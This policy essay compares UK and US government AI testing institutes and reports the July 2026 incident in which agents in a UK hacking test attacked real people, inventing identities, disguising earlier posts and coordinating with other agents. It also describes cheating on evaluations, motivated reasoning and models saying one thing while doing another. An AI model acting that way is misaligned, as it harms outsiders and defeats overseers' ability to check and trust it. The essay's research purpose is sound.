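A count of the institute's blog posts gives a rough check on all this. UK AISI's index lists 25 posts from before 14 February 2025 and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. The count below sorts each post by its title and one-line summary, using these rules:

- **Misuse:** hacking skill, weapons, crime, attacks on AI models, and safeguards against any of these.
- **Misalignment or autonomy:** models that act against or beyond their instructions, hide their abilities, copy themselves, automate AI research, or recognise or escape a test environment. Research on aligning, overseeing or controlling AI systems also counts.
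- **Both:** posts that clearly name dangers of both kinds.
- **Other:** everything else, including general testing methods, partnership announcements, progress reports, and studies of persuasion or the economy.

A hacking test counts as misuse even if the model worked alone, because a person chose the target. It counts as misalignment only if the post is mainly about something the model did without instructions.

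| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | From 14 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 (8%) | 19 (26%) |
| Misalignment or autonomy | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
| Both | 1 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Other | 20 (80%) | 34 (47%) |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The shares of posts on misalignment and on misuse both roughly tripled, as general posts about methods and the institute itself became less dominant. If security framing had pushed misalignment aside, its share should have fallen, or grown much more slowly than the share on misuse. The two subjects also stayed balanced over time, with seven posts on each from the renaming to the end of 2025, then 12 on misuse and 11 on misalignment or autonomy in 2026.

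Three of those 11 are about either the July 2026 incident, in which agents in one of the institute's own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, or similar behaviour in simulations. Without these three, the total for misalignment or autonomy since the renaming would be 15 rather than 18.

Different classification rules would also change the result. Seven of the 19 misuse posts mainly measure hacking skill, which an AI system acting on its own would also need. Moving them to "both" would leave misalignment well ahead. A stricter reader might not count the post about what an agent could learn about its test environment as misalignment. Someone with a broader view might add the studies of chatbot flattery and of whether chatbots admit to being AI, which are now in "other". Only five relevant posts predate the renaming, so the earlier percentages are especially sensitive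 to these choices.

The institute's own labels don't show whether these cases concern misuse or loss of control. AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* page groups RepliBench with work on cyberattacks. AISI also uses the label "Red Team" for both a new way of breaking through models' safeguards and its tests of sabotage by models.

Even if every post were sorted correctly, the number of posts would be a poor measure of effort. A short notice about a partnership counts as much as a benchmark that took a team months to build. The institute had researched more than 30 systems by December 2025, and most never had their own post.

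Secrecy probably also makes the count understate how much of the institute's work is on misuse. AISI's research agenda gave no details of its work on dual-use science, although this was one of its six risk domains. In the Trends Report, AISI withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Staff can usually describe a test for sabotage without helping a criminal, but describing a test involving pathogens could sometimes help one. Spending or staff numbers for each team would be a much better guide than the count.

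## Can a test built for misuse reveal misalignment?

In the count above, a hacking test falls under misuse because a person chose the target. But one such test also revealed AI systems acting against their operators' intentions. In July 2026, agents in one of the UK institute's hacking tests picked extra targets on their own, and these were real people and organisations.

### The July incident

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. They ran seven models on the two networks for a total of 122 runs, and each agent had to hack its way to a protected piece of data. In 10 of those runs, agents also took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. AISI counted 19 such actions.

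In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It proposed a code change to a public project on GitHub and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

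The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

This was misalignment in the sense used here, because nobody had told the agents to deceive or attack outsiders. There is much less evidence that the agents had aims of their own. AISI attributes all of this behaviour to their trying to finish the task. Staff didn't lose control of the agents for long, since they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The agents also didn't try to break out of the closed environment or attack AISI's own systems.

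### How AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Within minutes staff were reviewing the agent's actions, and they soon found the malicious code change.

The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran, but its general network monitoring picked up the traffic afterwards.

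The test conditions made misbehaviour easier. AISI had deliberately opened internet access, partly so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking attempts. In some runs, a faulty task prompt misled the agent into thinking it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. The instructions didn't forbid social engineering, because AISI had not thought that necessary for models with alignment training. These conditions don't explain all the misbehaviour, since in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

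The most difficult caveat is that the agents may not have believed their targets were real people. In August AISI said its evidence on this was mixed. An agent that attacks someone it believes is a character in an exercise has made a dangerous mistake, but attacking someone it has good reason to think is real is worse. The transcripts alone weren't enough to determine which had happened.

### Nine runs out of 43

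| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These rates are uncertain because the samples are small. A standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and from under 1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero rate for the other five models is even less certain, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a tenth of its runs would show no misbehavior in nine runs about 39% of the time.

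Even those intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's behaviour made the same behaviour easier for the next. AISI also says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. Most users don't remove a model's filters, tell it to break into a network, and leave it alone for hours on a task it may be unable to solve. AISI says that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports a partial exception: organisations that Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work receive it without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. For them the test was closer to real conditions,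 although defenders would rarely ask for an attack on a third party.

### Cheating in the week before

The incident was less surprising given a study AISI had published on 21 July, a week before the alert. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined rule-breaking in the institute's hacking tests. It defined cheating as an action that breaks a task's rules or falls outside its scope, and that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. An AI monitor searched the full record of each run for such actions.

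All five models in the study attempted to cheat. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 67 and 37 runs. These rates are higher than those the US centre found in its old test logs, but the centre counted only cheating that produced a successful solution, and the tasks were different. A separate study of more models, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), found that 21 of 22 cheated on hacking tasks under baseline conditions and that prompts alone could not eliminate the cheating.

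In AISI's study, cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. The institute inferred that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. It also tried two simple ways of catching cheating, asking models about their conduct and reading their written reasoning, but neither was reliable. When asked, models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, and their reasoning often didn't mention it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

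One example in the study closely resembles the July incident. Staff had misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI therefore already knew that combining an unsolvable task with open internet access could be risky. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

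### Running the attack again

In October the institute published a separate investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) focused on the supply-chain attack and on whether the model had good reason for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise.

When the record of an agent's work on a long task grows too long, the system routinely replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers used this feature by producing a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words, such as by changing "personas" to "people", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the accounts fell outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people.

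Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. They ran this experiment 225 times for each of ten models, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. In a separate experiment, they started from the same summaries and asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

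With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to describe the attack more often than not as harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

A plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while evidence that the target was real stopped none. Much of the problem seems to be that the model doesn't recognize what it shouldn't do without being told. The three runs in which it attacked despite the prohibition are harder to excuse, though the researchers note that operators would normally put a prohibition in the main instructions, not in a summary.

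Testers who had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have given it a good mark, because what the model said differed from what it did. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked in conditions where they said real people would be harmed. But that result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

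### Bad reasons, all pointing one way

Mythos 5 often said the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument it gave that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common, the model took a project file with instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, but many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that the challenge had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. It also cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the environment was fake, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

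Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions help a model complete its task.

A fixed assumption that everything in a hacking exercise is staged could explain part of this, since it would also lead a model to make mistakes in only one direction. But it wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as its attack went on. In 18 of 25 such runs, an AI grader judged that what the model had seen since the summary was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test. It found evidence for a link in only one. A fixed assumption also wouldn't explain the attacks that went ahead in conditions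 where the model, if asked, said that the target was real.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour, and they had little information about how the companies trained the models.

### A hundred simulated hacking tests

The single incident could have been peculiar to one task, so the institute also built a propensity evaluation around it. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to write 100 varied scenarios. In each, the agent faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. The suggested next steps never mention a supply-chain attack. Again, another AI system simulated everything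 outside the model.

In September, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In the October investigation, which used the same evaluation on eight models, the rates for Astra and Sol were slightly higher.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
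| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might well attack. A low rate in a propensity evaluation can therefore reflect a lack of skill, and testers also need a capability evaluation to tell whether it does.

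The September paper also tested how much clearer instructions help. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most, the researchers added a one-line instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a drop similar to the one after Mythos 5 was ordered not to attack.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. OpenAI's two earlier models never asked. Asking first is better than attacking without asking, and a human operator could have said no. GPT-6 Astra's high rate may be partly due to no human being there to answer.

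The main weakness of these tests is that they are simulated. In 89% of runs in the October set, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because of this. But it sometimes found faults that weren't there, as when it miscounted a 64-character code as 63 characters and took that as a sign of fakery. Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacks broke the task's rules whether or not the targets existed.

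Any error in the results for the newer Anthropic models is likely to be in the opposite direction, making the models look better aligned than they are. They raised the possibility that they were being tested for alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs, so their good results may partly reflect behaviour that appears only in such tests.

### Anthropic's version

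Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was published the same day as the institute's October investigation and agrees with it on the basic facts, including the nine runs out of 43. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". A developer has an interest in blaming the test's settings, so this admission strengthens the case that the model was at fault.

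According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The institute can't settle this from its own data.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published an analysis of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In July, the company had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, arguing that the models took the internet for a simulation. In September it withdrew that view and found "biased reasoning" and recklessness, much as the institute later did. It regretted having made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the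 model's own statements.

The UK incident was worse in two respects, because an agent left instructions for other agents and disguised its earlier posts. Anthropic said that in its own four incidents, no agents had tried to coordinate and none had concealed evidence.

Anthropic also built simulations. In one scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The institute's rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were far lower, at 1% and 0.3%. The two groups used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both sets of figures could be right. Both found a much higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the two newer models, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than any single rate.

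AISI said in August that it intended to have METR independently review the incident, and in October it was sharing the transcripts for that purpose. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

### Do hacking tests now double as misalignment tests?

The incident appears to support the continuity reading. By that argument, if agents reveal misalignment while hacking, a government that tests only for hacking will still find it, so the test's label hardly matters.

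A hacking test might reveal misalignment because it gives an agent a long and frustrating job, powerful tools and many opportunities to break the rules. It may also have an advantage over a test designed to study alignment, such as UK AISI's earlier scenarios about sabotaging research. Because it looks like a test of hacking skill, the model may have less reason to suspect that anyone is studying its conduct.

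But a hacking test's score shows only whether the agent reached its goal. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July, for example, reported how far the model got through a simulated network but not whether it stayed within its instructions. To get evidence of misalignment, somebody has to define what is out of bounds, search the records for violations and find out why they happened. After the July incident, this work took six named researchers almost three months and required new simulations. The institute, which had staff working on alignment, filed the resulting paper under "Alignment".

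Hacking tests also cover a narrow range of behaviour. The agent is told to attack something, so the test mainly shows whether it respects limits on the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond hacking challenges.

Making the tests safer will further reduce the overlap. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This restriction is plainly right because real people were the targets, but an agent without internet access can't show whether it would attack a stranger. Testers then have to simulate the opportunity, and some models detect the simulation.

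Transcripts may also become less useful. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the company's Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the targets as fake. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening.

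Misuse tests can therefore reveal misalignment, but whether they do depends on how testers use the records. The UK institute's cheating study, for example, searched the records of hacking tests built to measure misuse and produced a rate of rule-breaking for each model. The US centre has published no comparable rates for named models. An institute that reports only hacking scores has narrowed its testing, even if its records contain evidence of misalignment.

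### Was the discovery luck?

The opposite argument is that AISI discovered all this by chance. Its agent happened to use Tor, which happened to trigger a general security alert, and no propensity evaluation had shown any sign of the problem beforehand. Anthropic, which had more access to the model than anyone, conceded that its audits before release hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe.

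Anthropic's incidents show how long such behaviour can stay hidden without an alert. The company found the first three only by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Still, without luck AISI would probably have found the behaviour within weeks anyway, though by then the agents could have done more damage. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained unsanctioned actions, so a reviewer who read ten of those transcripts at random would have had about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. Once alerted, AISI also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

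Propensity evaluations are still useful for this kind of danger. A misuse test found a danger nobody had foreseen, but researchers needed a purpose-built misalignment test to measure it. When they built one, Mythos 5 failed it in 60% of runs. Nobody had built it earlier because nobody had thought of the situation. Anthropic said it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within its scope. Researchers learned from the accident what to simulate, and the simulations then showed that other models had the same fault.

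The arrangement also depends on developers' willingness to have their models' failures found this way. Anthropic paused some external hacking tests after the incident, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the model by October, too late to influence the launch.

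## Is the security framing the cause of what changed?

The researchers who traced Mythos 5's attacks worked for a body with "security" in its name, so the word alone doesn't stop testers from studying misalignment. It could still make such work less likely, though some researchers argue it could make the work easier to defend.

### How security language could narrow testing

English speakers tend to use "safety" for things that might be faulty, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attack. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, drew this distinction on the day the British government announced the UK institute's new name. It observed that the harms now in the institute's scope all had "a clear perpetrator". It compared focusing on misuse alone to ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe and worrying only about who flies it.

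If officials think of threats this way, they will write a mandate that lists what attackers might do, and managers will use the list to decide which teams to fund and which partners to find. Kyle's letter paired the new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and eWeek also named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research among the institute's partners. Such partners bring expertise and secret intelligence, but they mostly ask about attackers. Fewer officials have the job of asking whether an AI system will obey its operators. One exception is the Central AI Risk Function, a unit in the institute's own department. According to the House of Lords Library, it works with the institute on risks including loss of control.

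The choice of threat also affects how staff design a test. Suppose they are worried about a foreign intelligence service using a model to attack a power grid. The service would supply the goal and try to get around the model's refusals. To find the worst case, a tester removes the safeguards, orders the model to attack and measures how far it gets. The result doesn't depend on whether the model would attack unasked, because in this scenario someone tells it to. A tester can therefore leave out misalignment without deciding that it doesn't matter.

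The US centre's mandate refers to "demonstrable" risks, and a preference for these could narrow testing further. A rate of misbehaviour in an invented scenario is easier to dispute than a working exploit, which is easy to show to a minister. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that policymakers often respond to an AI risk only after a release, demonstration or jailbreak surprises them, when a "speculative" capability becomes urgent. But this preference delays work on misalignment more than it rules it out. After agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, misalignment was demonstrable too, and the American guidance on control incidents followed within months.

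In 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, their joint tests covered capabilities and, for one model, safeguards, but not whether models misbehave unprompted. Security language therefore can't be why they started testing this way, though it may have given them a reason to continue.

The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a different complaint, that national security arguments weaken the thresholds for acceptable AI risk. Weaker thresholds would change how a government responds to a bad test result more than which tests it runs, so the complaint could be right even in Britain, where misalignment testing grew.

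### How it could protect the work

Security language might also protect research on loss of control from political changes. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people associated "AI safety" with emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. An official who describes loss of control as a national security threat can keep working on it under ministers who dislike the word "safety".

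Several people have recommended or used this approach. A commenter on the blog of Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that safety is a moral argument about harm we might do to others, that security is a strategic argument about harm to ourselves, and that only the strategic argument would get states to cooperate. A guide for policymakers from Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) presents loss of control as a future threat to national security and society. Security specialists don't necessarily limit "security" to human attackers either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and workshops in that field, includes research on provably preventing particular actions by unaligned AI, such as copying itself out of a developer's systems.

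British politics offers some evidence that this works. After the head of MI5 raised the possibility that AI systems could evade human control, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning when he asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The House of Lords scheduled a debate on his question for January 2026. The House of Lords Library also records that the government commissioned RAND, a US-based research organisation, to study emergency preparations for loss of control. RAND published its report in July 2025, five months after the institute was renamed.

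The institute has also had the prime minister's attention. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which de Zoete and Burnikell warn that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

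It is less clear that the institute gained this influence because of its new name. According to The Star, the institute originated in a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer when he was prime minister. Its closeness to Downing Street may therefore be due more to this history than to the new name.

 

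Loss of control can also get official attention without security language. Stix and colleagues list a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that already address it.

### Other explanations

The US centre's emphasis on misuse is partly inherited. In late 2024 it had misuse guidelines and was also consulting experts about AI models that analyse or design chemical and biological sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) responded that December. According to its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the group later made it a main recommendation for the White House's action plan that the US centre prioritise biosecurity. Health researchers therefore wanted more misuse testing for their own reasons. This history explains much of what the US centre tests, but not why it published no misalignment tests as agents became more capable,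 while the British institute did publish some.

Shortages of money and staff might explain that. The centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and ABC News reports that a new director lost the job within days of being appointed in April 2026. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that the administration had proposed budget cuts for NIST and the centre. Pay is another obstacle, since new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap on most government pay, and senior researchers at least five times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

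Good propensity tests take a lot of staff time. The British investigation of Mythos 5 took months, so a small centre might well prefer ready-made benchmarks. But the centre found time to measure how often Chinese models repeat party narratives. The UK institute also pays less than the private sector, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. A small budget may not be a cause separate from the framing, because a government that considered misalignment a serious security risk could have paid for more testers.

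Rivalry with China explains parts of the American record that fear of attackers does not, such as the comparison of DeepSeek's running costs with an American model's. Carvao (2025) called the American renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". The Center for AI Policy thought the British renaming reflected a view of technology as national power. Both treat the new names as a result of government priorities rather than their cause. If they are right, the same governments might have tested the same things under the old names.

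Then, in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking. SecureBio credits the model with pushing cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda. British ministers Kendall and Jarvis responded in *AI cyber threats* (2026), telling business leaders that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, also said that other countries had taken an interest in the UK institute because of its Mythos evaluation. The institute's hacking tests were attracting foreign interest regardless of its name.

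In Washington, cyber officials gained influence over the centre at about the same time. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. His office later wrote to Protect Democracy declining to produce key documents about the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

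The dates help to separate the effect of the jump in hacking ability from that of the security framing. The centre's task list hardly changed between June 2025 and November 2026, and it included biological and chemical risks throughout. Yet the benchmarking that Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only hacking. The jump in hacking ability explains that shift much better than a mandate that hardly changed. But it can't explain the lack of misalignment results in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 assessments, because the centre published both in 2025, before the jump. Hacking also didn't displace misalignment in Britain, where the institute published almost equal numbers of posts on misuse and misalignment in 2026.

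Developers also limit what governments can test. In September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute regained access after 17 days. Dependence on companies can explain why the institute tested some models for sabotage and not others, but it can't explain the lack of American sabotage tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the US centre downloaded and ran that model itself.

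### Comparing the two countries

Both governments described testing as security work, but the results differed. So did much else.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in its stated remit | Yes, in its research agenda | Not named in its task list |
| Work on misalignment before the renaming | Research plan and outside partnerships | No comparable published programme |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |
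| Published tests for unprompted sabotage or attacks | Yes, on named models | None |

Britain's work on misalignment grew under the security framing, so security language alone is not enough to end such work. The Center for AI Policy had expected the UK institute to limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. That was a poor forecast for Britain, but it fairly describes most of the security tests the US centre has published.

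The comparison suggests that the definition of a security risk matters more than the use of the word "security". The UK institute counted loss of control among the risks to security, so staff who wanted to test a model for deception could point to a published plan. Their American counterparts would have had to argue that their mandate covered such tests.

But the definition is only one of the differences in the table. The eightfold difference in budget or the British institute's head start on loss of control could produce the same contrast even if the framing had no effect. The causes may also work together. An institute with enough staff can test for both misuse and misalignment, but a small one has to choose, so its mandate matters more. That explanation fits both countries, but many others would too, because there are only two cases and they differ in several ways.

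The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened under the old names. The UK institute might have published even more on misalignment had it kept "safety". The US centre had published no misalignment tests under its old name, so the framing can at most have stopped it from starting some. Even that is uncertain, because the centre keeps most of its evaluations private, while the UK institute publishes far more.

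The wording of the American mandate probably discouraged misalignment testing, because it gave a small staff a list of other things to do first, but how much it mattered is a guess. Records of the centre's internal decisions would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that managers had rejected a proposed misalignment test because it fell outside the mandate or for lack of money.

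## What does each reading predict about future work?

Outsiders may never see records of the US centre's internal decisions, but they will see what both institutes publish next. The British and American institutes' track records differ so much that there are now three possibilities to compare.

If testing has narrowed in both countries, the UK institute's misalignment tests should dwindle, and the US centre should be doing little or no such testing, even in private. If the work has continued in both, the US centre should be testing for misalignment but leaving most of the results unpublished. If testing has narrowed only in the US, the UK institute should keep testing for misalignment while the US centre does not.

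| What to watch | Narrowing in both | Continuity in both | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next US model assessments | Skill, hijacking and safeguards only | Also how often models deceive or break rules unprompted | As for narrowing |
| US results on American models' unprompted behaviour | None | At least one named model | None |
| Next UK trends report | Loss-of-control section shrinks or covers only skills | Section stays and covers tendencies | As for continuity |
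| System cards that credit government testers | Credit for misuse tests only | Both institutes credited with misalignment tests | Only the UK institute credited with them |
| Response to the next agent incident | Both governments contain it and move on | Both test whether other models would do the same | UK tests other models; US contains it |

Distinguishing the readings requires evidence from both countries, because a split predicts the same American work as narrowing in both countries and the same British work as continuity in both. The British record since 2025 already counts heavily against narrowing in both countries, a reading that can now be right only if Britain reverses course.

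### What would count as a failed prediction

These predictions can be tested only if it is clear beforehand what counts as a misalignment result. A reasonable standard is that the testers name the model, give it a chance to break its operators' rules without telling it to, and report how often it breaks them. Neither the US centre's cheating study nor its counts of Chinese party narratives would qualify.

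The next US assessments of Chinese open-weight models are a fair test of whether misalignment testing has continued, because the centre can run these models without anyone's permission. If the centre routinely tests for misalignment, at least one of the next three assessments should include a misalignment result. One assessment is not enough to judge by, since practical problems can limit what it covers, as Moonshot's hosting did with Kimi K3. If all three lack such a result, it will be hard to argue that the centre's public testing covers misalignment.

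For American models, one place to look is government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI before procurement. As both buyer and operator, the government has an interest in whether a model follows its operator's instructions.

Another sign would be a wider set of tests before release. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to consider reviewing replication, autonomous AI research and high-impact use inside AI companies, and recommended using the centre's expertise for these reviews. The executive order that followed in June covered only hacking. Continuity would become more likely if officials announced that they had added replication or autonomous research to the benchmark, although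 both are mainly matters of capability.

The UK institute's first trends report came out on 18 December 2025, so an annual successor would be due about now, though a delay would mean very little. The institute has since measured cheating, continued sabotage and unsanctioned attacks. If a second report left out all three, that would be the clearest sign yet of narrowing in Britain.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, could reveal government tests that the US centre doesn't publish. A card that credits the centre with testing for unprompted deception would be good evidence of continuity, while one that credits it with cyber or biology tests would fit all three possibilities. But developers decide what to include and have little reason to publicise an embarrassing result.

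### What all three possibilities predict

More cyber tests would not show which reading is right. Models are getting better at hacking, governments are worried about it, and even an institute deeply concerned with misalignment would keep measuring it. Further US comparisons with Chinese models, a final version of the uplift guidance, and more advice on containing agents would not settle the question either. Ministers' warnings about losing control are also weak evidence, because a government can worry about a danger without testing for it.

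A fall in the number of government tests would also be ambiguous evidence of narrowing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who proposed a US-led body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. If such a body took over testing, governments might do less of every kind. This would count as narrowing only if they gave up misalignment tests while keeping their hacking tests.

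### Does the White House Accord cover misalignment?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page agreement covers misalignment by name, unlike the US centre's task list.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls:

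- Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

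"Alignment" here has its technical meaning, unlike in the 2025 action plan's passage on Chinese Communist Party talking points. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording about unintended hacking to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. That wording would clearly cover an agent that attacks a third party's software without being asked.

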